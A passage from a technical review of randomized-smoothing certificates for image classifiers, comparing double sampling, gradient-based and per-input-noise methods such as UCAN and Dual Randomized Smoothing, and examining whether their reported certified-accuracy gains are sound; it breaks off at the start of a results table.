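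They therefore use a generalised Gaussian, which multiplies the Gaussian density by a power of the noise length that favours short vectors, and adjust its scale to keep the root-mean-square length the same. On CIFAR-10, the middle 80% of lengths then run from about 0.72 to 1.24 times that value. For ImageNet, the second distribution is the same noise cut off at a maximum length. The cutoff keeps the shorter half of the noise vectors unless p_A is above about 0.976. For CIFAR-10 and MNIST (images of handwritten digits), the second distribution is a generalised Gaussian with a 20% smaller σ.

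**Measured gains.** The baseline is the tightest certificate that uses p_A alone, computed for the generalised Gaussian with all 100,000 votes. Both certificates are tested on the same networks, which were trained with that noise, and on the same 1,000 test images per dataset, with the same total failure probability. For each certificate, the certified accuracy at each radius is the best among three noise levels. The following percentages are for networks trained simply on noisy images.

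| Dataset | Certificate | R = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Standard | 96.9 | 88.4 | 57.6 | 25.5 | 6.2 | 0.9 |
| MNIST | Double sampling | 97.0 | 89.8 | 61.6 | 34.1 | 10.6 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 41.3 | 18.9 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Double sampling | 42.7 | 20.6 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 47.0 | 33.2 | 21.4 | 13.7 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
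| ImageNet | Double sampling | 48.4 | 35.3 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 11.0 | 5.7 |

Li and colleagues also tested two more advanced training methods. Across the three methods, three datasets and twelve radii from 0.25 to 3.0, double sampling had higher certified accuracy in 102 of 108 comparisons and tied in the other six. The average gain was 3.4 percentage points on MNIST, 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on ImageNet. The paper's text reports gains of 6 to 9 points on MNIST, 2 to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 2 to 5 on ImageNet. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 averages are below these ranges, while the ImageNet average is within its range.

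The gains in the table can also be measured as increases in radius at a fixed share of certified images. On ImageNet, double sampling certifies 18.7% of images at radius 2.0. The standard certificate reaches that share at a radius of about 1.68, so the radius from double sampling is 19% larger. At radius 1.0, the same calculation gives gains of 9% on ImageNet, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on MNIST.

These gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The 5.0-point gain on ImageNet at radius 2.0 is about three standard errors even if we treat the two results as independent, and pairing the results by image would normally reduce the standard error.

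The ImageNet procedure needs a small correction. If all the votes under the original noise agree, the method draws the remaining votes under that noise too, which avoids the 5% loss described above. Li and colleagues justify this by bounding only that branch's failure probability. Adding the other branch's failure probability raises the bound from α to 2α. Halving α would restore the guarantee and shorten the radii by less than 1%.

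The gain from a tighter bound depends on how the network was trained, so even a matched comparison measures that gain only for a particular kind of network. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radius on ImageNet, but that network was trained with ordinary Gaussian noise and smoothed with the generalised kind. Training with the matching noise raised certified accuracy for both methods and narrowed the gap between them. A plausible reason is that the original network had rarely seen very long noise vectors, so its errors were concentrated on them, as in the lower rows of the simplified example.

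**Compared with ordinary smoothing.** The experiments isolate the effect of the bound but not the effect of changing the noise to suit it. The CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues for ordinary Gaussian noise, taking the best noise level at each radius, give a rough idea of the second effect:

| Noise | Certificate | R = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
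| Ordinary Gaussian | Standard | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 17 | 14 |
| Generalised Gaussian | Standard | 56.1 | 41.3 | 27.7 | 18.9 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Generalised Gaussian | Double sampling | 57.4 | 42.7 | 30.6 | 20.6 | 16.1 | 12.5 |

Changing the noise lowers certified accuracy by 2 to 5 points, and double sampling recovers part of the loss. Ordinary noise with the standard certificate remains slightly ahead at every radius. The networks come from different training runs, and Cohen and colleagues used ten times as many test images, so differences of a point or two may not be meaningful. But Li and colleagues also found that, with stronger training methods, ordinary noise with the standard certificate did as well as their own combination or slightly better. They suggest that training designed for double sampling might change this.

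### Certificates from several noise distributions

Double sampling uses one additional noise distribution, but the idea extends to any number. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, also from 2022, proves that with enough distributions, the certificate can come as close as desired to the smoothed classifier's true robustness. The construction divides the space around the input into small cells and measures the base classifier's answers in each one. The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension, though prior knowledge of the decision boundary can reduce that number considerably.

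Much of the paper's analysis concerns noise drawn uniformly from a ball. If a base classifier returns the same class everywhere, its true radius is infinite. But the certificate is based only on the classifier's outputs inside the ball, so it must hold even if the classifier returns another class everywhere outside. In 3,072 dimensions, moving the ball by 2.4% of its radius puts half of its volume outside the original ball. The certified radius is therefore 2.4% of the ball's radius, even if all the probabilities are known exactly.

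A second measurement with a ball 10% wider would solve this if it were exact. If the classifier assigned the same class to every point in the wider ball, the smaller ball could move by 10% of its radius and still contain only points of that class. That distance is four times the original certified radius.

The same measurement is useless when made by sampling, because the smaller ball takes up only about 10⁻¹²⁷ of the larger one's volume. Even after 100,000 unanimous votes, another class could occupy 0.007% of the larger ball, which is more than enough to contain the whole region in question. With 100,000 samples, a second ball can help only if it is less than about 0.3% wider than the first.

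The paper also tested how often the single-noise certificate is loose on real networks. For three CIFAR-10 classifiers, trained with uniform noise of radius 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, it compared the vote at the training radius with the vote at a radius 0.05 larger. If the certificate were tight, the winning class would have to lose votes as the radius grows, but it gained votes for nearly half of the correctly classified images.

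This is evidence that the certificate is loose for many images, although sampling error can determine the direction of the change when nearly all votes agree. The test keeps the network fixed but computes no improved certificate, so it doesn't show how much larger the certified radius could be or provide a gain to compare at an equal number of votes. The wider balls were also more than 6% wider than the originals, which is too wide for votes sampled from them to tighten a certificate.

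### Certificates from gradients

Two papers from 2020, *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* and the work of Levine and colleagues on second-order certificates, use the gradient of p_A, which describes how steeply the vote changes with the input. The noise and the smoothed classifier stay the same, and the same votes can be used to estimate both p_A and its gradient.

For example, let p_A be 0.8. The standard radius is 0.84σ, and its worst case is a half-space classifier whose p_A falls by 0.28 per σ of distance at the input. A measured slope of at most 0.14 per σ rules out that half-space. The worst remaining classifier returns the winning class only between two parallel planes, 1.02σ from the input on one side and 1.68σ on the other. Moving the centre of the noise 1.01σ towards the nearer plane lowers p_A to one half, so the certified radius is 1.01σ, which is 20% larger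 than the standard radius. If the slope is zero, the radius is 1.27σ, so using the gradient can add at most 51% at this p_A.

Estimating the gradient is the difficult part because it has one component for each of the d input dimensions. With N votes, the error in the estimate has length about √(p_A d/N), in units of 1/σ. At p_A = 0.8 and N = 100,000, this is 0.16 for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, while the largest possible slope is 0.28. Taking the dot product of estimates from two independent halves of the sample removes the bias from these errors, but the remaining uncertainty grows with the square root of d.

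This helps to explain why *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* used such large sample budgets, which it also gave to its standard baseline.

Li and colleagues concluded that neither gradient method was visibly better than the standard ℓ2 certificate at 100,000 votes. They were presenting a competing method, but the sampling errors above also support this conclusion, especially for ImageNet.

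## Certificates that rest on unsound per-input noise

Double sampling and the gradient methods certify a smoothed classifier that adds the same kind of noise to every input. Other methods choose the noise separately for each input, because the best choice varies a lot. An image far from any decision boundary can tolerate heavy noise and get a large radius, while an image near a boundary needs light noise for the vote to be correct. Some of the largest gains in the literature come from these methods, but in several cases the radius belongs to a different classifier from the one whose accuracy the paper reports.

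### A different classifier at every input

Let σ(x) be the noise level that a method chooses for the input x. Given an input z, the deployed system g computes σ(z) and takes a majority vote under that noise. For a fixed input x, let h_x be the classifier that uses the noise level σ(x) for every input, so that it agrees with g at x. The standard procedure, run at x, proves that h_x returns the same class at x and x + δ for every δ shorter than σ(x)Φ⁻¹(p_A).

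An attacker, however, sends x + δ to g. Since g never receives x, it uses the noise level σ(x + δ) and returns the answer of h_{x+δ}. The certificate at x applies to h_x, not h_{x+δ}, so it is sound for g only if something else guarantees that the two classifiers agree at x + δ. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues prove that a constant noise level throughout the certified ball is enough to guarantee this.

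Eiras and colleagues acknowledge this gap for ANCER. They write that each classifier with fixed noise is robust, but that the certification of the whole system is "not necessarily sound". They therefore store earlier inputs and their certified regions, which then affect later answers. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) notes that methods with per-input noise commonly need extra assumptions of this kind, which makes them hard to compare with other methods under the standard protocol.

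Without such a repair, the reported radius is still valid for h_x. But certified accuracy on 10,000 images combines results from up to 10,000 classifiers, each chosen using the image it is scored on, so there may be no single classifier with that accuracy.

### A counterexample in two dimensions

Súkeník and colleagues constructed a case in which such a certificate is false. The case uses the original version of a 2020 method by Alfarra and colleagues, which starts from an initial σ and adjusts it step by step to increase the radius. The base classifier returns "inside" for points within distance 1 of the origin and "outside" for all others.

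At the point (50, 0), nearly all noisy copies land outside the disc even under heavy noise, so the radius keeps growing with σ, and only the number and size of the search steps limit it. Suppose the search ends at σ = 20. At the origin, less noise gives a larger radius, so a search that starts from σ = 0.25 lowers σ. The first two rows of the table describe this system, using σ = 0.25 for the origin and assuming exact probabilities. The last row shows what would happen at the origin with σ = 20.

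| Input | Noise level | Class returned | Share of votes | Radius from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (50, 0) | 20 | outside | 99.9945% | 77 |
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | inside | 99.97% | 0.85 |
| (0, 0) | 20 | outside | 99.88% | 60 |

The origin is 50 away from the first point, within the certified radius of 77, but the system returns a different class there. Allowing for sampling error with 100,000 votes would only reduce the radius to about 72.

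The radius of 77 does hold for the classifier that uses σ = 20 everywhere. That classifier returns "outside" at every point, so it is robust but can't recognise the disc. On a test set containing both points, the per-input method would classify both correctly and report a radius of 77 for one of them. Using σ = 20 for both would misclassify the origin, and using σ = 0.25 for both would limit the radius certifiable with 100,000 votes to at most 0.95.

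### Why a 5% change in noise is enough

Súkeník and colleagues concede that this example is extreme, since the two noise levels differ by a factor of 80. In high dimensions, a far smaller difference can void a certificate.

For a CIFAR-10 image x and σ = 0.5, the length of the noise is almost always close to 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Suppose the base classifier returns class A for any point more than 27.0 from x, and class B otherwise. Class A gets 97.8% of the votes, and the standard formula gives a radius of 1.0. If a tiny perturbation makes the system choose σ = 0.475, the typical noise length falls to 26.3 and A gets only 2.2% of the votes. The 5% reduction in noise is enough to reverse the prediction, and the perturbation itself hardly matters.

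This base classifier is artificial, but a certificate based on p_A alone has to cover it. Súkeník and colleagues calculate how much the noise can differ between two points before p_A at the first gives no guarantee at the second. At p_A = 0.99, the noise at the second point may be at most 3.9% weaker for CIFAR-10 and 0.5% weaker for ImageNet. These limits assume no distance between the points, and any distance makes them stricter.

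They also prove that varying the noise cannot increase the radius that p_A and σ(x) justify at x. The standard formula therefore gives an upper limit on the radius provable from these two numbers, and a method that applies it without checking the noise nearby may overstate that radius but cannot understate it.

Published methods did little to keep σ(x) steady. Alfarra and colleagues used a single noisy copy in each step of their search, so two runs on the same image could end at different noise levels. Súkeník and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the σ(x) chosen by such a search varies by only a few percent across a whole certified ball. For image classifiers, their case rests on the lack of a proof that σ(x) stays this steady, rather than on a successful attack.

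### UCAN's defence

UCAN, from October 2025, is an example. Its most successful version uses two small networks to set the noise for each image. One maps the image x to a mean shift μ(x), and the other maps the shifted image to a noise scale σ(x), each with a value for every coordinate. The base classifier then votes on copies of the form x + μ(x) + σ(x)ε, where ε is ordinary Gaussian noise and the multiplication is coordinate by coordinate.

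*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* discusses the soundness problem at length and attributes it to earlier methods. It describes their noise as depending on both the clean input and the perturbation. UCAN's noise, by contrast, depends only on the clean input, so it stays the same for every perturbation considered during certification. The certificate is meant to cover perturbed inputs conceptually, without generating noise for them. On this view, UCAN doesn't need ANCER's memory, and the paper counts that as an advantage.

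The accompanying theorem defines the prediction at x + δ as the majority vote over

f(x + δ + μ(x) + σ(x)ε).

The shift and the scales are those of x, and μ(x + δ) and σ(x + δ) appear nowhere in the proof. For one given x, both are constants, so the theorem is the ordinary result for fixed unequal noise, applied to h_x. (The printed proof contains an algebraic slip, multiplying x itself by σ(x), but the appendix proves the fixed-noise result correctly.)

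UCAN's proof holds the noise fixed, but its prediction algorithm generates the noise parameters from each input before voting. Under attack, the input is x + δ, so the two networks compute μ(x + δ) and σ(x + δ). The noise therefore depends on the perturbation in the same way as in earlier methods, which also compute their noise from the input they receive.

To hold the per-input noise fixed in practice, the system would need the clean image x while it classifies x + δ. But a system with access to x could classify x instead, and no perturbation would affect its prediction.

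### Certifying an arbitrary labelling

A further test of the theorem, which does not come from any of the cited papers, uses the mean shift. The UCAN paper observes that the shift does not appear in the formula for the certified region, and concludes that a well-chosen shift can raise p_A without affecting the guarantee. That is correct for a fixed shift, because adding the same pattern to every image can be treated as part of the base classifier. If the shift may depend on x, the same reasoning can certify any labelling at all:

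1. For each class c, choose a typical image t_c for which f returns c on 99% of noisy copies at σ = 1.
2. Choose any rule L that assigns a class to every input. It can be an ordinary network with no defence against attacks.
3. For every input x, set the shift to μ(x) = t_{L(x)} − x and keep all noise scales at 1.

The shifted image x + μ(x) then equals the typical image of class L(x). The base classifier returns L(x) on 99% of the noisy copies, so every input meets the theorem's conditions and gets a certified radius of about 2.3.

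If L has more than one class, some two inputs 0.1 apart have different labels, because the label has to change somewhere. Each input's certified ball of radius 2.3 contains the other input, so the smoothed classifier would have to return both classes at both points, which is impossible. The theorem therefore can't hold for a single classifier that answers all inputs, although it holds for each h_x separately.

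The deployed system would behave exactly like the undefended network L. For any input z, it would compute L(z), move z to the typical image of that class, add noise, and return L(z). Every adversarial example for L would therefore also fool the supposedly certified system. Yet if L classified 95% of clean test images correctly, UCAN's calculation would report 95% certified accuracy at radius 2.3.

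Ordinary smoothing protects a classifier because f receives only noisy versions of the input. A per-input shift also gives f information computed from the input before noise is added. A small perturbation can change that information as much as it could change the output of any undefended network.

Limiting how quickly the shift μ varies with the input would restore a guarantee. Suppose the noise scales are constant and μ changes by at most k times the distance the input moves. The centre of the noise then moves at most 1 + k times as far as the input, so the sound radius is the reported radius divided by 1 + k. With k = 9, a reported radius of 2.25 would fall to 0.225. The UCAN paper sets no such limit for its networks.

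### How far UCAN can shift an image

The theorem allows shifts of any size, but in UCAN's experiments the networks that generate the noise end in a hyperbolic tangent function, multiplied by 1.0 for per-input noise. This limits each coordinate's shift to between −1 and 1. Because pixel values range from 0 to 1, such shifts can still turn any image into practically any other, which is all the construction above requires.

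The UCAN paper also mentions that the noise parameters "are constrained to be positive". The noise scales must be positive, but it's unclear whether the constraint also applies to the shifts. If it does, the networks can only make pixels brighter and generally can't reach a typical image of another class.

They could still encode a label. Each of the ten classes could have its own 307 of the 3,072 coordinates, scattered at random across the image, and raising those coordinates by 1 would signal the class. Their sum would then exceed the sum for any other class by about 307. Noise with σ = 1 changes this difference by about 25, and the image's own content typically changes it by about 6 or less. A base classifier that compares the ten sums would almost never be wrong, and the theorem applies to any base classifier.

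None of this proves that UCAN's trained networks pass on labels. However, several published results suggest that the shifts carry a lot of information about the image:

- The paper reports that the networks generate large mean shifts to compensate for strong noise, and that objects remain recognisable even with noise scales near 1.
- On CIFAR-10, UCAN reports an enclosed radius of at least 2.25 for 65% of images. Since 100,000 votes limit Φ⁻¹(p_low) to 3.81, every coordinate of those images must have had a noise scale of at least 0.59. With ordinary noise of 0.5, the network of Cohen and colleagues classified only 66% of images correctly at radius 0, which requires little more than half of the votes.
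- In the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any coordinate, UCAN reports 48% certified accuracy at 16 grey levels. The formula it uses requires noise scales of at least 0.91 in every coordinate. If no scale exceeds 1, as the stated settings imply, f must also have been right on at least 99.97% of noisy copies. Ordinary training at σ = 1 achieves a bare majority on about the same share of images.

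UCAN's fixed noise patterns, which can't carry information about individual images, gained far less in the enclosed radius. Removing the per-input shifts while keeping the per-input scales would show how much of the difference the shifts explain, but the scales would still raise the same soundness problem.

A more direct test would be to attack the complete system by searching for a perturbation smaller than the reported radius that changes the final class by changing the generated noise. One success would disprove a reported certificate, but a failed attack would not replace the missing proof. The paper reports certified accuracy and running times but no such attack.

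### The 182.6% improvement

UCAN's best-known result is a 182.6% relative improvement in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. At radius 2.25, it certifies 65%, compared with 23% for the best earlier method in the table, a gain of 42 percentage points. The comparison uses the enclosed radius, so the shape of the certified region does not inflate the gain.

The 23% is the result for a method by Wang and colleagues, which the table lists as "Sample-wise". According to Súkeník and colleagues, this method divides the input space into regions that each have a constant noise level and keeps every certified ball inside one region. It therefore satisfies a condition that UCAN never checks, so the images counted in the two percentages do not have the same guarantee. Elsewhere, the UCAN paper presents the 182.6% as an improvement over ANCER and RANCER, but its table has no result for either at radius 2.25.

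The networks and their training also differ between the compared methods. UCAN trains a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 together with the networks that generate its noise. The 15 earlier methods used various architectures and training procedures. ANCER, for example, used the smaller ResNet-18. At least some of the rows for these earlier methods match figures published elsewhere.

Eiras and colleagues tested ANCER on networks from three training methods, and the choice matters a great deal. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, at the radii that both papers cover:

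| Result | R = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANCER, as listed in the UCAN paper | 84 | 80 | 67 | 34 | 15 | 11 |
| ANCER, MACER training | 84 | 80 | 67 | 34 | 15 | 11 |
| ANCER, SmoothAdv training | 83 | 81 | 73 | 48 | 30 | 17 |
| ANCER, Gaussian training | 86 | 85 | 77 | 53 | 31 | 17 |
| UCAN | 85 | 83 | 81 | 77 | 73 | 68 |

The UCAN paper lists ANCER's results for the MACER-trained network, the weakest of the three from radius 0.5 upwards. With Gaussian training, ANCER certifies 53% of images at radius 1.0, compared with the 34% listed, and slightly exceeds UCAN at radii 0 and 0.25. All the ANCER results come from the version with memory, and Eiras and colleagues made the system abstain whenever two certified regions overlapped.

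Some of the published improvements use the stronger ANCER results. At radii 0.5 and 1.0, the UCAN paper reports gains of 5.2% and 45.3% over the best baseline. These fit baselines of 77% and 53%, the values for ANCER with Gaussian training. The best baseline values in the table, 67% and 45%, would give gains of 20.9% and 71.1%. The weaker row therefore makes ANCER look worse but doesn't inflate these two percentages. It doesn't affect the 182.6% figure either, since even the Gaussian-trained version falls from 17% at radius 2.0 to 10% at radius 2.5.

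The text also gives ANCER 31% at radius 1.25, where the table is blank. Eiras and colleagues report 31% for the Gaussian-trained network, but at radius 1.5. In another apparent copying error, the MNIST table lists the same ten values for Cohen and colleagues as the CIFAR-10 table. The repeated values don't change the headline gain on MNIST, because other baselines are stronger.

On CIFAR-10, UCAN reports certified accuracy at radius 2.25 of 57% by proxy radius and 65% by enclosed radius. A single system could not produce both figures, because its proxy radius is never smaller than its enclosed radius, so its accuracy by proxy radius would be at least as high. UCAN has two training objectives, one for each measure, which probably explains the difference.

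UCAN's headline gain on ImageNet, 121.1%, uses the proxy radius. At radius 3.5, UCAN reaches 42% certified accuracy, against 19% for the best earlier method. By enclosed radius, UCAN reaches 38% and the gain is 100%. UCAN's certified accuracy by enclosed radius is lower than ANCER's in the same table at radii up to 1.5 (53% against 58% at 1.5) and higher from radius 2.0 (50% against 44% at 2.0).

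## What per-input noise gains once the certificate is sound

The certificate at x covers a classifier that uses the noise level σ(x) everywhere, but the deployed system chooses its noise separately for each input. A sound method therefore has to control what the system does near x. It can store x and reuse its answer, vary the noise slowly enough for a proof to hold, or prove that the choice of noise stays the same throughout the certified ball. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* does none of these. Each approach has a drawback, and the remaining gain depends heavily on which fixed-noise classifier is the baseline.

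### Remembering earlier inputs

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, search for the noise level that gives an input its largest radius, then run the standard certificate at that level. To prevent contradictions, their system stores every input with its class and certified ball. It compares each new input with the stored balls of other classes:

- If the new input lies inside such a ball, it takes that ball's class, and its own ball shrinks to fit inside.
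- If it lies outside but the two balls overlap, it keeps its own class, and its ball shrinks until the overlap is gone.

Suppose the memory holds an image labeled "cat" with radius 1.0, and the system classifies a new image as "dog" with radius 0.5. If the new image is 0.7 away from the stored one, the system returns "cat" with radius 0.3. If it is 1.2 away, the system still returns "dog", but reduces the radius to 0.2.

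Wang and colleagues' method, which keeps the noise constant within each region of the input space, also relies on memory. According to Sun and colleagues, the method creates these regions as test inputs arrive, so its answers depend on earlier inputs and it cannot process inputs in parallel.

Once the system has stored x, memory guarantees that every later input in the ball around x gets the same class. But if an attacker sends x + δ before the system has stored x, there is no ball around x yet, and the system may return the wrong class. It then stores that class with a ball around x + δ, so if the clean image arrives later and lies in that ball, it gets the wrong class too. Eiras and colleagues, whose ANCER method uses the same kind of memory, acknowledge that the order of inputs can change the results.

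In their experiments, Alfarra and colleagues never found two overlapping balls with different classes, so the memory never changed a radius. This is weak evidence about attacks, because the balls of ordinary test images rarely meet. Two random CIFAR-10 photographs are typically almost 20 apart, while few of the certified radii exceed 2.5. An adversarial image, however, lies inside the ball of its clean original by construction.

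The measured gains are substantial. These are certified accuracies in percent for networks trained on noisy images, with the best setting at each radius:

| Dataset | Noise | R = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed | 79.9 | 58.3 | 40.1 | 20.2 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Per input | 77.2 | 64.5 | 47.8 | 27.6 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet | Fixed | 66.6 | 58.2 | 49.0 | 37.4 | 27.8 | 19.4 |
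| ImageNet | Per input | 67.8 | 61.4 | 53.6 | 42.0 | 30.4 | 23.4 |

Both rows for a dataset use the same trained networks, so training does not explain the difference. The per-input rows do have one advantage, because Alfarra and colleagues also chose the best number of search steps for each radius.

The search can also choose a noise level above the largest fixed one. On ImageNet, with networks from SmoothAdv training, per-input noise certifies 6.2% of images at radius 4.0, while fixed noise certifies none. But the fixed levels stopped at σ = 1.0, where 100,000 votes cannot certify a radius above 3.81. A larger fixed level might also have certified some images at radius 4.0.

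These gains are meaningful only within one paper. Eiras and colleagues tested the same method on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and type of training. At radius 0.5, they got 51% with fixed noise and 62% with per-input noise. Their fixed-noise result is higher than the per-input result of Alfarra and colleagues.

The search also does not always help. The best noise level for an input gives a radius at least as large as the starting level does, provided the class stays the same, but the search is approximate and may not find it. With MACER training, Eiras and colleagues found that per-input noise lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 24% to 17%.

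The search increased certification time on ImageNet from 109.5 to 136.0 seconds per image. The time to compare a new input with the memory grows linearly with the number of stored inputs. Eiras and colleagues suggest using faster search structures and resetting the memory whenever the model changes. But a reset ends the protection for everything stored before it.

### Letting the noise vary slowly

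Súkeník and colleagues avoid memory by making σ a fixed function of the input that changes slowly. For some small rate r, any two inputs x and x′ must satisfy

|ln σ(x) − ln σ(x′)| ≤ r‖x − x′‖.

The rate limits how much the noise can change at each distance from x, and the certificate has to cover the worst case. The resulting guarantee doesn't depend on which inputs the system has seen before.

The worst base classifier is no longer a half-space. If the noise is weaker at the second point, the worst classifier returns the rival class inside a large ball, like the artificial classifier whose vote reversed when the noise fell by 5%.

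Súkeník and colleagues derive a limit on how much weaker the noise can be. Let the noise levels at the two points be σ₀ and σ₁, with σ₁ smaller, and let d be the number of coordinates. The top-class probability p_A at the first point guarantees nothing at the second if

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p_A)/d)).

At p_A = 0.99, a slightly tighter version of this limit allows a reduction of at most 7.6% for MNIST, compared with the 3.9% for CIFAR-10 and 0.5% for ImageNet given earlier. The permitted reduction is roughly proportional to 1/√d, so ImageNet images of 256 × 256 pixels, which have 64 times as many coordinates as CIFAR-10 images, allow about an eighth of the reduction.

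The average distance between images also grows with the square root of d, so σ has more distance over which to change. But larger images need more noise, and more noise tightens the limit on r. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that the relative difference in noise between two random test images must still shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

A rough calculation, which is not from their paper, shows what this means for the radius. In high dimensions, the effects of moving the input and changing the noise combine approximately like the two short sides of a right triangle. The certified radius is then about

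R ≈ σΦ⁻¹(p_A) / √(1 + 2dr²σ²).

For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, this gives:

| Rate r | Largest ratio of noise levels between images 20 apart | Share of the standard radius that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 93% |
| 0.03 | 1.8 | 65% |
| 0.07 | 4.1 | 34% |

Using σ = 0.25 for some photographs and σ = 1.0 for others therefore reduces the radius by about two thirds. At r = 0.01, both the loss and the possible gain are small. For example, raising the noise for an image from 0.5 to 0.61 would lengthen its radius by only about 10%, even if the extra noise left p_A unchanged.

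Súkeník and colleagues tested a function of this kind on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They report that it reduces some problems of ordinary smoothing but still needs improvement.

### Trying the heaviest noise first

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* introduces a method, now known as Multiscale, that chooses among a few fixed noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. It starts with the heaviest noise and returns the top class if it gets more than half of the votes. Otherwise it tries the next level down, and it abstains if no level produces a majority. The base classifier is a diffusion model that removes the noise from an image, followed by an ordinary image classifier.

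The certificate must guarantee that the noise level that gave the answer keeps its majority and that no heavier level develops a majority for another class. Suppose that at σ = 1.0 the correct class gets 45% of the votes and its main rival 20%, and that at σ = 0.5 the correct class gets 90%. The correct class keeps its majority at σ = 0.5 up to a radius of 0.64, and the rival cannot reach a majority at σ = 1.0 within 0.84. The certified radius is the smaller value, 0.64. If the rival had 40% of the votes at σ = 1.0, the radius would be only 0.25.

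An image that wins a majority at the heaviest level keeps the radius it would have had with that noise alone, apart from small sampling effects. The cascade can therefore add certified images to those of the heaviest level but hardly lose any. This is visible in the CIFAR-10 results, where every row uses the same classifier and the same fine-tuning method for the denoiser:

| Noise | R = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
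| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ = 0.25 | 90.3 | 61.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 75.1 | 53.3 | 32.5 | 15.3 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 52.6 | 36.7 | 24.9 | 16.1 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of all three | 79.6 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 16.2 | 8.8 |

Compared with σ = 1.0, the cascade gains 27 points at radius 0 and 3.8 points at radius 0.5, but almost nothing at radius 1.0 and above. Compared with σ = 0.25, it loses 10.7 points at radius 0 and 21.4 points at radius 0.5.

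The loss at small radii occurs because the cascade always tries heavy noise first. If the correct class gets 52% of the votes at σ = 1.0, the cascade stops there and certifies a radius of 0.05. The same image might get 99.9% of the votes at σ = 0.25, for a radius of 0.77. The cascade also can't correct a wrong majority at a heavy level. Before fine-tuning, such confident mistakes accounted for 14.5 of its 19.5 percentage points of error.

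The choice of baseline matters just as much for the headline result on ImageNet. The paper reports that certified accuracy rises from 30.6% to 72.5% at radius 0 and from 12.6% to 14.1% at radius 2.0, compared with a baseline at σ = 1.0. Ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.25 already reaches 78.8% at radius 0.

At radius 2.0, the cascade without fine-tuning scores 14.6%, two percentage points above σ = 1.0 alone. With 10,000 votes, only the σ = 1.0 level can certify so large a radius, so cascading can't explain the increase and something else must differ between the two runs.

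### Certifying the choice of noise

*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, from December 2025, applies smoothing to the choice of noise as well as to the class. It works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 copies of the input with noise of σ = 1.0. On each copy, a network called the variance estimator votes for one of the permitted noise levels.
2. Compute the radius R_σ within which the winning level cannot change.
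3. Draw 10,000 new copies with the winning noise level, let the classifier vote, and compute the usual radius R_c.
4. Report the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

Sun and colleagues prove that the result is sound. Within R_σ of x, the system uses the same noise level as at x, so it agrees with the fixed-noise classifier h_x. Within R_c of x, the class predicted by h_x does not change. Both statements hold within the smaller of the two radii, so the system's prediction is constant there.

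The two votes share the failure probability. By the union bound, the chance that at least one certificate is false is at most α + β, the sum of their failure probabilities, even if the errors are correlated. Sun and colleagues use 0.0005 for each vote, which barely shortens the radius.

This guarantee doesn't depend on the order of inputs, and the noise level can change by a factor of four from one region to the next. The limit derived by Súkeník and colleagues doesn't apply because the noise must be constant inside each certified ball. Applying the standard theorem of Cohen and colleagues to h_x gives the same result, although Sun and colleagues attribute the freedom to vary the noise to their own proof technique, which bounds how fast Φ⁻¹ of the vote share can change.

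This freedom weakens the certificate near the border between two regions, where R_σ falls to zero however safe the class is. A longer list of noise levels can make this worse. When Sun and colleagues added σ = 0.75 to the levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell at every radius they list, including from 41.28% to 35.03% at radius 0.5. A likely reason is that more options split the estimator's votes and shorten R_σ.

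The proof also allows a different classifier for each noise level. The estimator then routes each input to one of these specialists, and R_c can come from any valid certificate for that specialist. In a test with two specialists, stronger specialists improved the whole system, but R_σ still limits the final radius.

At N = 10,000, certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 22.58 seconds on average, compared with 14.07 for standard smoothing and 20.21 for Multiscale. Multiscale needs 42.21 seconds if it has to try all three levels. The additional 60% over standard smoothing isn't a serious obstacle to a fair comparison, because spending the same time on extra votes would increase standard smoothing's maximum radius by only about 4%.

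Training takes more compute because the estimator's label for each training image is the noise level that gives the largest radius, and finding it requires several certifications per image. For ImageNet, this took 128 graphics cards 42.2 hours, or about 5,400 card-hours. Tests on CIFAR-10 suggest that a fifth of the training images would be enough, with little loss.

### The gain over Multiscale and over fixed noise

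Two versions of *Dual Randomized Smoothing* report slightly different CIFAR-10 results. One difference is that the estimator's training labels come from 100 votes per noise level in one version and 10,000 in the other. The table includes the fine-tuned results from both. The fixed-noise envelope is the best of the three fixed-noise results at each radius.

| Method | Fine-tuned? | R = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
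| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
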